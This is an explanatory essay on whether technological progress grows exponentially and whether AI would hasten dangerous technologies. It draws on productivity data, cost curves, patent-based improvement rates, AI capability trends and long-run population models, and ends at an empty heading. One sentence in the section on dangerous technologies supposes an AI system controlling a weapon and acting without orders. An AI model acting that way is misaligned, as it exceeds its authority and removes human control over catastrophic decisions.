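# Whether technological progress is exponential, and whether AI brings dangerous technologies sooner

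## What it means for technological progress to be exponential

Technological progress is exponential if technology grows by the same percentage in each period, so that every doubling takes the same time. Economists, historians and engineers have argued for decades about whether it grows this way. A newer dispute is whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do research would shorten the time between discoveries, including those that people could use to do great harm.

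Whether technological progress has been exponential does not settle whether AI will bring dangerous technologies sooner. Suppose progress has been linear, with one major discovery every ten years. If AI then makes research ten times as fast, a major discovery will arrive every year, which the past rate would not have predicted. If progress has instead been exponential for two centuries, AI might push it above that trend, or might only sustain the trend as earlier technologies did. Either way, the growth rate of technology as a whole does not determine how many of the new discoveries are dangerous.

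The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress as a whole speeds up. The economist Thomas Philippon found in *Additive Growth* (2023) that productivity rises in a straight line, and other economists hold that new ideas take ever more effort to find. Some people expect AI to bring a century of discovery within a decade, while others expect slow experiments and slow institutions to hold research back. People also disagree about whether faster discovery would increase the total danger, since protective technologies would arrive sooner too.

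### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, while linear growth adds the same amount. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) gives the example of a set of 100 publications that grows by 10% a year, reaching 110 after one year and 121 after two. The yearly gain rises from 10 to 11 because the 10% applies to a larger total. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling.

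For continuous growth at rate *k*, a quantity that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀e^(*kt*) after *t* years. It has doubled when e^(*kt*) equals 2, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *k*, or 0.693/*k*. At 7% a year that is about ten years. (If growth compounds once a year at rate *r*, *k* is the logarithm of 1 + *r*, which makes a small difference: 4.10% a year gives 17.3 years and not 16.9.)

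The table follows a quantity that starts at 100 and doubles in its first ten years, under each shape.

| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 100 every decade | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Exponential | Doubles every decade | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Superexponential | Doubles once in the first decade, twice in the next, then three times, then four | 100 | 200 | 800 | 6,400 | 102,400 |
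| S-shaped | Flattens towards a ceiling of 500 | 100 | 200 | 320 | 413 | 463 |

All four agree at year 10, which is partly why the dispute has lasted. Philippon works out how long an observer would have to wait to tell a straight line from an exponential. If both start at 1 and grow at rate *b*, the distance between them after *t* years is e^(*bt*) − 1 − *bt*, or roughly (*bt*)²/2 early on. With growth of 2% a year and measurement errors of 1%, the distance reaches twice the typical error after about ten years. He adds that the task is harder with real data, because the trend can shift and the observer has to estimate it.

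A limit can take much longer to show up in the data. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, traced the efficiency of steam engines, meaning the share of the fuel's heat that they turn into work. From 1742, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold every thirty years, doubling roughly every 23 years. After more than a century of this exponential growth, improvement slowed from about 1850 as engines neared the limits imposed by thermodynamics and the available materials.

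Whether growth in technology as a whole must also level off is a separate question. Bornmann and colleagues agree with the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who thought S-shaped growth more plausible for science because people and money are finite. Kurzweil accepts that any one method eventually reaches its limits, but argues that a new method then replaces it and growth continues.

### What people measure

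People who disagree about the shape of progress are often measuring different things.

The cleanest of them is the performance of a single technology, such as the accuracy of clocks, the light from a watt of electricity, or the number of transistors on a chip (the subject of Moore's law). These are physical quantities, and some of the records run for centuries. But *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) notes that hardly anyone has collected long series of this kind for software or clinical medicine. Choosing what to measure also takes judgment. Lienhard kept only improvements that engineers had clearly wanted and that ingenuity alone limited, so he left out the height of buildings and the weight of ships. And a curve for an old technology doesn't show the new one that will replace it. Mechanical clocks improved smoothly until the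 1920s, and then electrical and atomic clocks superseded them.

Counts of discoveries (papers, patents, listed inventions) are broader measures, but they give trivial and great discoveries equal weight. Lists of important inventions avoid that problem, but Singh and colleagues point out that they take a great deal of expert labour to compile and give too much weight to single inventions where progress came through a long series of small ones.

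Growth in the number of publications and patents does not necessarily mean proportionate growth in knowledge. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) covers 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Their citation networks grew exponentially, but knowledge, which the study defines as the reduction of uncertainty in such a network, grew linearly.

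That definition matters a lot, because the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory is a logarithm, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. If the study's index behaves similarly, its straight line would be compatible with exponential growth in, say, the number of things people know how to make. The choice of what to count can also change the shape of the curve. According to *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022), the number of Wikipedia articles has grown a little slower than linearly and the number of Wikipedia categories a little faster.

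Economists usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), which covers the whole economy. Nobody observes TFP directly, as the essay *Is growth linear, not exponential* explains, so economists take the growth of output, subtract the part that extra capital and labour account for, and treat the remainder as technology in a broad sense. Philippon sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That is growth of 2.5% in the first year but only 1.25% forty years later, when TFP reaches 2, so a steady addition looks like a slowdown to anyone who expects a steady percentage. He compared linear and exponential models on data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the linear model forecast better in all 23.

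A reply in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges this result by pointing to an analysis in which exponentials fit better over longer periods. According to that analysis, the linear model does well on recent data mainly because of its assumptions about random errors, and much less because of its assumptions about growth.

In Philippon's longer history, the yearly additions become larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A line that steepens three times in four centuries looks much like an exponential when viewed as a whole. *Physics World* reports that researchers who found linear growth in scientific knowledge similarly think sudden changes of slope may have led earlier researchers to mistake it for exponential growth.

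Total factor productivity (TFP) is a poor measure for judging whether AI brings dangerous technologies sooner, because it weights each technology by its effect on economic output. A warhead that sits in a silo for fifty years has almost no effect on output.

The time between discoveries of a given importance is much closer to what people worry about, but it has the weakest data. Somebody has to decide which discoveries are equally important, and recent ones are easier to remember but harder to judge. Kurzweil relies on this measure when he says that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade.

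He tells a story about what follows from it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written an essay for *Wired* that warned of dangerous new technologies, and a Nobel laureate on a panel dismissed the warning: self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules were a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that a hundred years of such progress would take only 25 calendar years. (A rate that doubles every ten years actually needs about 30 years to deliver that much. Kurzweil also claims that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would close some of the difference.)

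### Whether discoveries come closer together

If a technology's performance doubles every two years, its fiftieth doubling takes as long as its first. Progress measured in doublings is therefore steady, even though the performance curve keeps getting steeper.

If the total number of discoveries made so far, *N*, grows at rate *g*, new discoveries arrive at a rate of *gN* a year, and the average gap between them is 1/(*gN*). With 100 discoveries and 4% annual growth, four new ones arrive each year, or one every three months. After about 17 years, the total has doubled to 200 and the gap has shrunk to about six weeks.

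Exponential growth in the total number of discoveries, *N*, is enough to produce this crowding, and the growth need not be superexponential. If *N* grows linearly, the gap between discoveries stays the same. If *N* follows an S-curve like the one in the table, the gap shrinks until *N* reaches half its ceiling and then lengthens again. The claim that technology is exponential therefore implies shorter gaps if it refers to the number of discoveries, but does not by itself imply them if it refers to performance.

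The contrast is weaker if absolute performance matters. Suppose a technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and a new and worrying use becomes possible at each of 100, 200, 300 and 400. The technology reaches 100 after 13.3 years, 200 two years later, 300 fourteen months after that, and 400 after another ten months. If the thresholds are instead at 100, 200, 400 and 800, the technology reaches them two years apart. Nobody has a general rule for where real thresholds lie, so we can't use a smooth performance curve alone to predict when a particular use will become possible.

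If AI suddenly multiplied the rate of discovery by ten, the three-month gap would fall to about nine days. Growth along the trend, at 4% a year, would take 58 years to shorten it that much.

All these gaps are averages. If discoveries arrive at random, at an average of one every three months, about one gap in seven lasts more than six months. *Breaking the waves*, a statistical study of basic innovations, found that their numbers vary more between periods than a purely random process would produce, although the evidence did not support stronger claims of clustering. A run of major discoveries within a few years is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

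### Dangerous technologies, and where AI comes in

A dangerous technology is one that could, in a single use, kill very many people or do damage on that scale. Examples are nuclear weapons, a pathogen engineered to spread and kill, and a means of cutting off a large country's electricity for months. Cars are not included, because each crash kills few people, even though the total is very large. A technology can be dangerous while nobody is using it, so nuclear weapons have been dangerous since 1945, including in the years when nobody used one in war.

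AI might discover a dangerous technology that does not yet exist, and for this risk the speed of discovery matters. The gap formula also applies to dangerous discoveries if they make up a steady share of all discoveries. If one in a hundred were dangerous (an invented figure), four discoveries a year would mean a dangerous one every 25 years, and a tenfold speed-up would shorten that to two and a half years. The formula does not apply if the share changes as science advances, or if AI speeds up some fields much more than others.

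AI might also put an existing dangerous technology in the hands of more people or groups, without making any discovery come sooner. If *n* holders each have a chance *p* of using it in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each holder's chance is one in a thousand, the combined chance is about 1% a year with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. These numbers are also invented, and real holders are not independent (they deter and imitate each other), but they show how wider access alone can do great damage in a decade.

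AI might also raise the chance that those who already have such a technology use it, which would raise *p* in the formula. For instance, it might introduce a false alarm during a crisis, or control the weapon and act without orders. If each of ten holders' yearly chance of using the technology rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the yearly chance that at least one of them uses it rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. The same AI system could affect more than one of these quantities. For example, a system that designs a new pathogen might also help someone make it.

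## The case that individual technologies improve exponentially

The best evidence for exponential progress comes from single technologies, because researchers can follow one price or physical quantity for decades. Computing is the famous case. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) find that beer and offshore gas pipelines improve along the same kind of curve as computer chips, at a much lower rate. They quote and disagree with Bill Gates's suggestion that computing misled people into expecting the same progress elsewhere.

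If that is right, technologies normally improve at a constant percentage rate, and chips are unusual only in how high that rate is. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes records in which the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months and the cost of beer in Japan halved about every twenty years.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. People now use "Moore's law" for the general claim that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. If the cost starts at *c*₀ and falls at rate *m*, it reaches *c*₀e^(−*mt*) after *t* years.

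Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacturing, proposed Wright's law in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. If *Q* is cumulative production, cost is proportional to *Q*^(−*w*), so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). With *w* = 0.38, that factor is 0.77, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, whether it takes a year or a decade.

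Moore's law makes cost depend on the date, while Wright's law makes it depend on cumulative production, *Q*. The two laws are equivalent if *Q* grows exponentially. If it grows at rate *g*, then *Q* is proportional to e^(*gt*), and *Q*^(−*w*) is proportional to e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tests this relation on 51 products. For solar panels, cumulative production grew at 31.8% a year and the price fell at 12.1% a year, which implies a *w* of 0.121/0.318, or 0.38. Estimating *w* directly from prices and production also gives 0.38. The relation holds for most of the other products too. Part of the reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out swings in yearly output and so looks like a steady exponential.

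Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old rate. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, the price would halve every 11.5 years under Wright's law, but still every 5.7 years under Moore's law. Growth is likely to slow at some point. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) describes how many technologies spread along an S-curve. Once yearly output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly, even if engineers have not reached any physical limit. Solar output may keep growing for some time. The paper's forecast for 2050 is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy that people consume today, though its 90% range runs from 18 to 290 trillion.

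Which law is closer to the truth also affects whether people can speed up a technology's progress. Many people read Wright's law as learning by doing, meaning that engineers learn more as their factory produces more. Raising production would then lower costs sooner. But causation can run the other way, since a cheaper product sells better. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military goods in the Second World War, when governments raised output for reasons largely unrelated to price. It found that growing experience and a trend independent of it accounted for roughly equal shares of the fall in cost. Moore's law, taken literally, treats progress as independent of effort, which is hard to believe for chips given how much the number of researchers working on them has risen.

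### How well the laws forecast

Many curves can fit past data, so a better test of a law is how well it forecasts. Nagy and colleagues tested six laws using cost and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data before a given date, compared its forecasts with what happened next, and repeated this for every date they could. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a year's delay, a law in which cost depends only on the current scale of production, and two combinations of these.

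Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law slightly behind at long horizons. One combined law, which let cost depend on both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. Among the remaining laws, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The errors also grew faster than in proportion to the forecast horizon. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. For electricity from household solar panels, data up to 2009 gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

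Farmer and Lafond explain this widening by replacing the ordinary trend line with a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the cost ended up. A trend line instead assumes that the cost will return to the line after a bad year.

In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

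*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average rate. (A further correction matters only when *m* is small.) The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks piling up. The second comes from not knowing the true rate, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong rate does more damage every year. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*. So if a forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back, ignorance of the rate contributes as much to the error as all the future shocks together.

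For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues give a yearly shock of about 0.153 and a record of 41 years. From these, the formula forecasts that the price in ten years will be about 30% of today's, though an error of typical size would put it between 17% and 51%. The twenty-year forecast is 9% of today's price, with a range from 4% to 21%. The price is fairly sure to fall, but how far is much less certain. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

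They tested the model on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The errors were about as large as the model predicted once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. Few other ways of forecasting technology come with a known margin of error. Experts, by comparison, predicted for several decades that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it turned out to cost.

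Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. Those dropped included crude oil, maize, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 13% a year. The exclusions were reasonable because they wanted to study improving technologies, and they report that removing various other series made little difference to the results. But they selected the sample for improvement, so the study can't show that technologies in general improve. Coal, which they discuss but did not include, has cost about the same after inflation since 1890.

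The rest of the sample is not random either. Lafond and colleagues point out that the database comes from published experience curves, and that a large part of it consists of chemicals from one consulting firm's 1972 book. Researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve for a product that got cheaper than for one that didn't.

Many of the series are also too short to show their shape. The cost of ammonia fell at about 7% a year over a record of 13 years, which is little more than one halving. The Japanese beer record covers less than one. Over so few halvings, an exponential and a straight line are hard to tell apart, for the same reason that they were in Philippon's work on productivity. The transistor record covers about 27 halvings in 38 years, which a straight line could not fit. The evidence for an exponential shape is therefore strongest for the fastest technologies. For the slow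 ones, the studies show mainly that assuming a constant percentage fall is good enough for forecasting.

Ignoring changes in quality, by contrast, understates progress. Cost per unit counts a television set from 1970 and one from 2000 as the same product, so it misses most of the improvement. Farmer and Lafond think that units that account for quality would make the forecasts more accurate, but adjusting every series would have taken far too much work.

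### How fast technologies improve

Because data were scarce, Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates from patents. They sorted 97% of American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technological domains, each a group of inventions that serve the same function by the same means. The average estimated rate was 19.2% a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. A few very fast domains raise that average, but more than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year and so take over five and a half years to double.

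The table converts five of their rates, treating each as a continuous rate, as their equation does.

| Domain | Improvement rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Enzymatic reactions for making, detecting or copying biological molecules | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
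| Network management, especially client-server software | 228.8% | 3.6 months |

(If the rates compound once a year instead, the last doubling time becomes seven months, and the slow ones barely change.)

Singh and colleagues estimated most of these rates rather than measuring them. They had measured improvement rates for only 30 technologies, so they used a regression on those 30 to estimate the rates for all 1,757 domains from how central each domain's patents are in the network of patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citation, leading from older inventions to newer ones, pass through it. The rationale is that a field whose inventions connect to many others can borrow more from progress elsewhere. In earlier work on the measured technologies, the correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate was 0.8.

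The formula they obtained is

rate = e^(6.22*X* − 4.97)

apart from a small upward correction, where *X* is the domain's average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in *X* nearly doubles the estimated rate. Patents drawn at random would average 0.5, and the formula would credit them with an improvement of at least 15% a year. Singh and colleagues checked that the averages for real domains do not follow the bell curve that random draws would produce, which suggests that the method picks up something real.

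The fastest estimated rates are the least certain. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give a range of 3% to 65% a year for the domains that researchers had measured by then. An estimate of 228.8% is more than three times the top of that range. The twenty fastest domains all depend on software, for which there are few long records to check the estimates against. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is better supported, because those slower rates fall within the range that researchers have measured.

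A technology can also improve faster than the rate for its own domain or a related one would suggest. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover only 13 years of DNA sequencing, the cost of sequencing halved about every ten months, while the table gives a 12-year doubling time for enzymatic reactions.

The 1,757 domains add little evidence that improvement is exponential, because the method assumes this of every domain and estimates only the rate. The support for that assumption comes from a few dozen measured technologies.

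Basnet and Magee offer an explanation of why exponential improvement should be common but its rate should vary so much between technologies. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the more ideas there are, the more new ones they can make, and the stock of ideas grows exponentially. How much a technology gains from these ideas depends partly on how closely its components interact. Someone who changes one part of an engine may have to redesign several others to handle the weight or waste heat, and many good ideas never make it into the product. Software engineers can often change one module and leave the rest alone. Technologies also differ in how much they improve when their size changes. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its costs by about 40%, while making transistors smaller improves them in several ways at once.

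Basnet and Magee designed this model to produce exponential growth, so that result is not independent evidence for the model. But the model can explain why software domains are at the top of Singh and colleagues' list and why candles, handles and hammocks are near the bottom.

### S-curves and series that slowed

Improvement in any single design tends to level off, as it did with Lienhard's steam engines. Studies of components and product generations have found many such S-curves. Singh and colleagues reply that the flattening is usually limited to one firm or one generation of products. They cite the equipment that aligns patterns on a chip during manufacture. Its performance seemed to level off but then improved further.

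The strength of this reply depends on how broadly one defines a technology. If the technology is "storing information", then punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks form one long record. If each is a separate technology, the same record contains several S-curves. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new design arrives at about the time the old one levels off, and raises the ceiling by a similar multiple. This has happened in computing for more than a century, but that doesn't guarantee the next design will arrive on time. Analysts also often plot only record-breaking performance, so their curves can flatten but never fall.

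Progress slowed in several computing technologies. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) collected examples in response to popular books that described nearly all information technology as exponential. For about twenty years, the capacity of a chip of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar also slowed. The cost of a gigabyte on a hard drive fell exponentially for about thirty years until 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat up to the time of the survey.

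Processors are the clearest example of how the choice of measure can determine whether a technology appears to improve exponentially. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and ended up far below what a 2002 industry forecast had projected. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially, as manufacturers put several processors on one chip. The number of computations that a dollar buys also kept to its trend, at least until 2014.

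Computations per dollar seems the fairest measure, since it is close to what buyers care about and nobody picked it after the other series failed. But it doesn't support the claim that every aspect of computing improves exponentially. The slowdowns also don't refute Farmer and Lafond, whose data contain several breaks in trend. The breaks add to the forecast errors, but the errors were still predictable on average. However, someone who relies on one particular series can't count on its error being close to that average.

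### Doubling times that shrink

Another objection is that some technologies have improved faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six series for storing, transmitting and processing information. Three measured performance (bits stored in a given volume, data sent per second, calculations per second) and three measured the same things per dollar. Five of the six began in the nineteenth century, so they covered mechanical calculators and single cables as well as modern chips and optical fibre.

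Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter, *λ*. The curve is an ordinary exponential when *λ* is zero. When *λ* is below zero, growth is superexponential, and the doubling time shrinks every year by 0.693 times the size of *λ*. For example, if *λ* were −0.1 (an invented value), a doubling time of two years would shrink by about 25 days each year and reach zero after 29 years. They found that *λ* was significantly below zero for all six series, so they rejected the plain exponential for each.

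A doubling time of zero means infinite performance, which is physically impossible, so a curve of this kind must break down before then. The dates it implied were also far too uncertain to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues therefore tried other curves. Two exponentials joined at a single break did better than the original curve on five of the six series, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. A double exponential, which Kurzweil favours, did worse than the original on four. The differences were too small for them to choose between the curves.

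The choice between these two curves greatly affects forecasts, because they lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely after it. The doubling time should keep shrinking for as long as the trend lasts if it has been shrinking all along, but it may have been constant since a single rise in the rate of improvement, perhaps when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues warn that their fits describe the past and may not predict anything, and they mention a 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so they end at about the time that clock speed stalled and improvement in DRAM slowed.

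This is consistent with the success of Moore's law in the forecasting tests, which covered a few decades at most. A curve that bends only slightly over a century looks nearly straight over twenty years on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a plain exponential may be a reasonable approximation for spans of fifty years or less.

### AI's own record

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

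In a year, a two-hour horizon grows to about seven hours if it doubles every 196 days, and to about 34 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The shorter doubling time in recent years could mean that progress is superexponential, or that the rate rose once around 2024 and has been constant since. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in century-long records, and METR's record is only a few years long. A March 2026 correction by METR also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

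METR can no longer tell with its current tasks whether models' time horizon is still doubling at the same rate. It puts the strongest model on its chart at 16 hours or more, but regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them, and it has too few of these.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore also shows faster growth from 2024, but the rate has been steady since then.

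Steady growth in points does not mean that AI's abilities grow linearly. The points have no natural zero, so a doubling of the score would be meaningless. If the index works as test-scoring models usually do, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of passing a given test by a constant factor, so steady growth in points means exponential growth in those odds. A different scale could bend the line in either direction. The index is a safer guide to whether the pace has changed, but the steady stretch is only about two years long. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, in a forecast two years beyond that stretch, uncertainty about the underlying rate would add as much error as everything that might happen in the meantime.

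## The case that growth has sped up over the long run

Records of single technologies rarely go back more than a century or two. Some people make a bolder claim about technology as a whole, which is that its percentage growth rate has risen over thousands of years, so growth has been superexponential. Kurzweil's version is the best known, but economists have tested theirs on better data.

### Kurzweil's milestones

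Kurzweil first proposed his law of accelerating returns in a 1999 book. He argues that people use the tools of one generation to design and build the next, so better tools lead to faster improvement. He adds that when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds up its improvement further. He also applies the law to biological evolution, so his history begins with the first cells.

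In that history, the earliest steps of life took billions of years, and the first human technologies, such as sharp edges and fire, took tens of thousands. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil therefore expected about 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century, measured at the 2001 rate. He calls the result the Singularity, a word mathematicians use for a point where a quantity becomes infinite, though he accepts that growth rates will stay finite.

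At his rate of one doubling a decade, paradigm shifts should be between five and six times as frequent in 2026 as they were in 2001. If one came every four years in 2001, one should now come about every eight or nine months. Whether that has happened depends on which events the person drawing up the list counts as paradigm shifts.

The physicist Theodore Modis drew up the list behind Kurzweil's best-known chart. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, says he grouped 302 milestones from fifteen timelines into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges that the data are weak. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he added them. Only one dated timeline, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period. Most of the others came from specialists who listed events in their own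 fields.

Recent events are probably over-represented as well. Someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He concedes that this bias towards the recent past could by itself explain the crowding.

His dates fit that suspicion. He puts the printing press 539 years before 2000, the steam engine 223 years before, and electricity and the aeroplane 100 years before. On average, each milestone on his list is a little less than half as old as the one before it. A sequence like that always converges on the year its author counts from. Someone in 1750 with the same selective memory would have found history speeding up towards 1750.

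Modis also used the list to make forecasts. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so that a shorter gap meant faster change, and fitted two curves. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and had them arriving every six days by 2022. A bell-shaped curve, in which change peaks and then slows, put the next one in 2033. Modis's later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none of the milestones the exponential predicted had appeared.

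Modis's bell curve has not predicted much better than the exponential. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, which is 14 years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the bell curve did. The last four gaps between milestones on this newer list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they are still shrinking, though less steadily than before. Modis expects the next milestone around 2050 and a slowdown after that. But his new curve peaks just after the last of the 13 milestones he fitted it to, so none of those data show the decline. Milestone lists are weak evidence for both Kurzweil's acceleration and Modis's slowdown.

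### More people, more ideas

Population figures depend less on subjective judgment. The economist Michael Kremer used them to test a different kind of feedback, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas allow more people to live. The cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it, so a large population gets more inventions without paying more for each.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a percentage rate of *gp*, where *p* is population and *g* is research productivity per person. The second is that, for most of history, better technology raised population rather than income, because families grew until income fell back to a basic level. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology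 supports about 3% more people. Population then grows at a rate of about 3*gp*, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

In Kremer's figures, population took about 1,100 years to double from 100 million in 500 BC to 200 million in AD 600. It then took about 900 years to reach 425 million, 300 to reach 900 million, 120 to reach 1.8 billion, and 50 to reach 3.7 billion in 1970.

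Kremer tested the model on 37 periods since one million BC. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure overstates how well the model fits, because it depends mostly on the last few periods, when population and its growth rate both rose steeply. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, each extra billion people was associated with about the same increase in growth, but population accounted for only 62% of the variation.

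A separate test compares regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. If size had made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have had a one in 24 chance of ranking in this order of technology.

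This is suggestive, but there were only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could farm. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, it needs a research productivity more than six times what Kremer estimated from world population. With that higher value, it still predicts only about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

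### Growth that becomes infinite

Kremer's model is one case of a more general equation,

d*y*/d*t* = *a y*^(1+*b*)

where *y* is the size of the population or economy, and *a* and *b* are constants. The percentage growth rate is *ay*^*b*. If *b* is zero, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, the rate is 2^*b* times as high after each doubling, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−*b*) times as long.

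In Kremer's simple model *b* is 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25. However many of these intervals one adds up, the total never exceeds 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries. The full solution is

*y* = *y*₀(1 − *t*/*t*\*)^(−1/*b*), with *t*\* = 1/(*ab y*₀^*b*)

and *y* becomes infinite at time *t*\*. An exponential never does this, however fast it grows.

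In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. His own estimate, applied to the three billion people alive in 1960, implies that population would have become infinite in 2023, when it was about eight billion.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020), then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a similar equation to the value of the world's annual output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a war in the model changes all the history that follows. In runs starting in 10,000 BC, one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000.

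Roodman hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. But in the model, starting from 2019, the chance that output would never become infinite was only one in 10⁶⁹. The median date for output to become infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years. These odds assume that the model's equation is right, so they don't test whether it is.

Like the superexponential curves for computing, the equation must break down before output becomes infinite, and it already fits recent decades badly. Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion ten years before the explosion and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies that *b* is about 0.56 and that each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the last. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. On the trend line, it should have taken about 13, and the next should take nine.

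### A smooth curve or a few jumps

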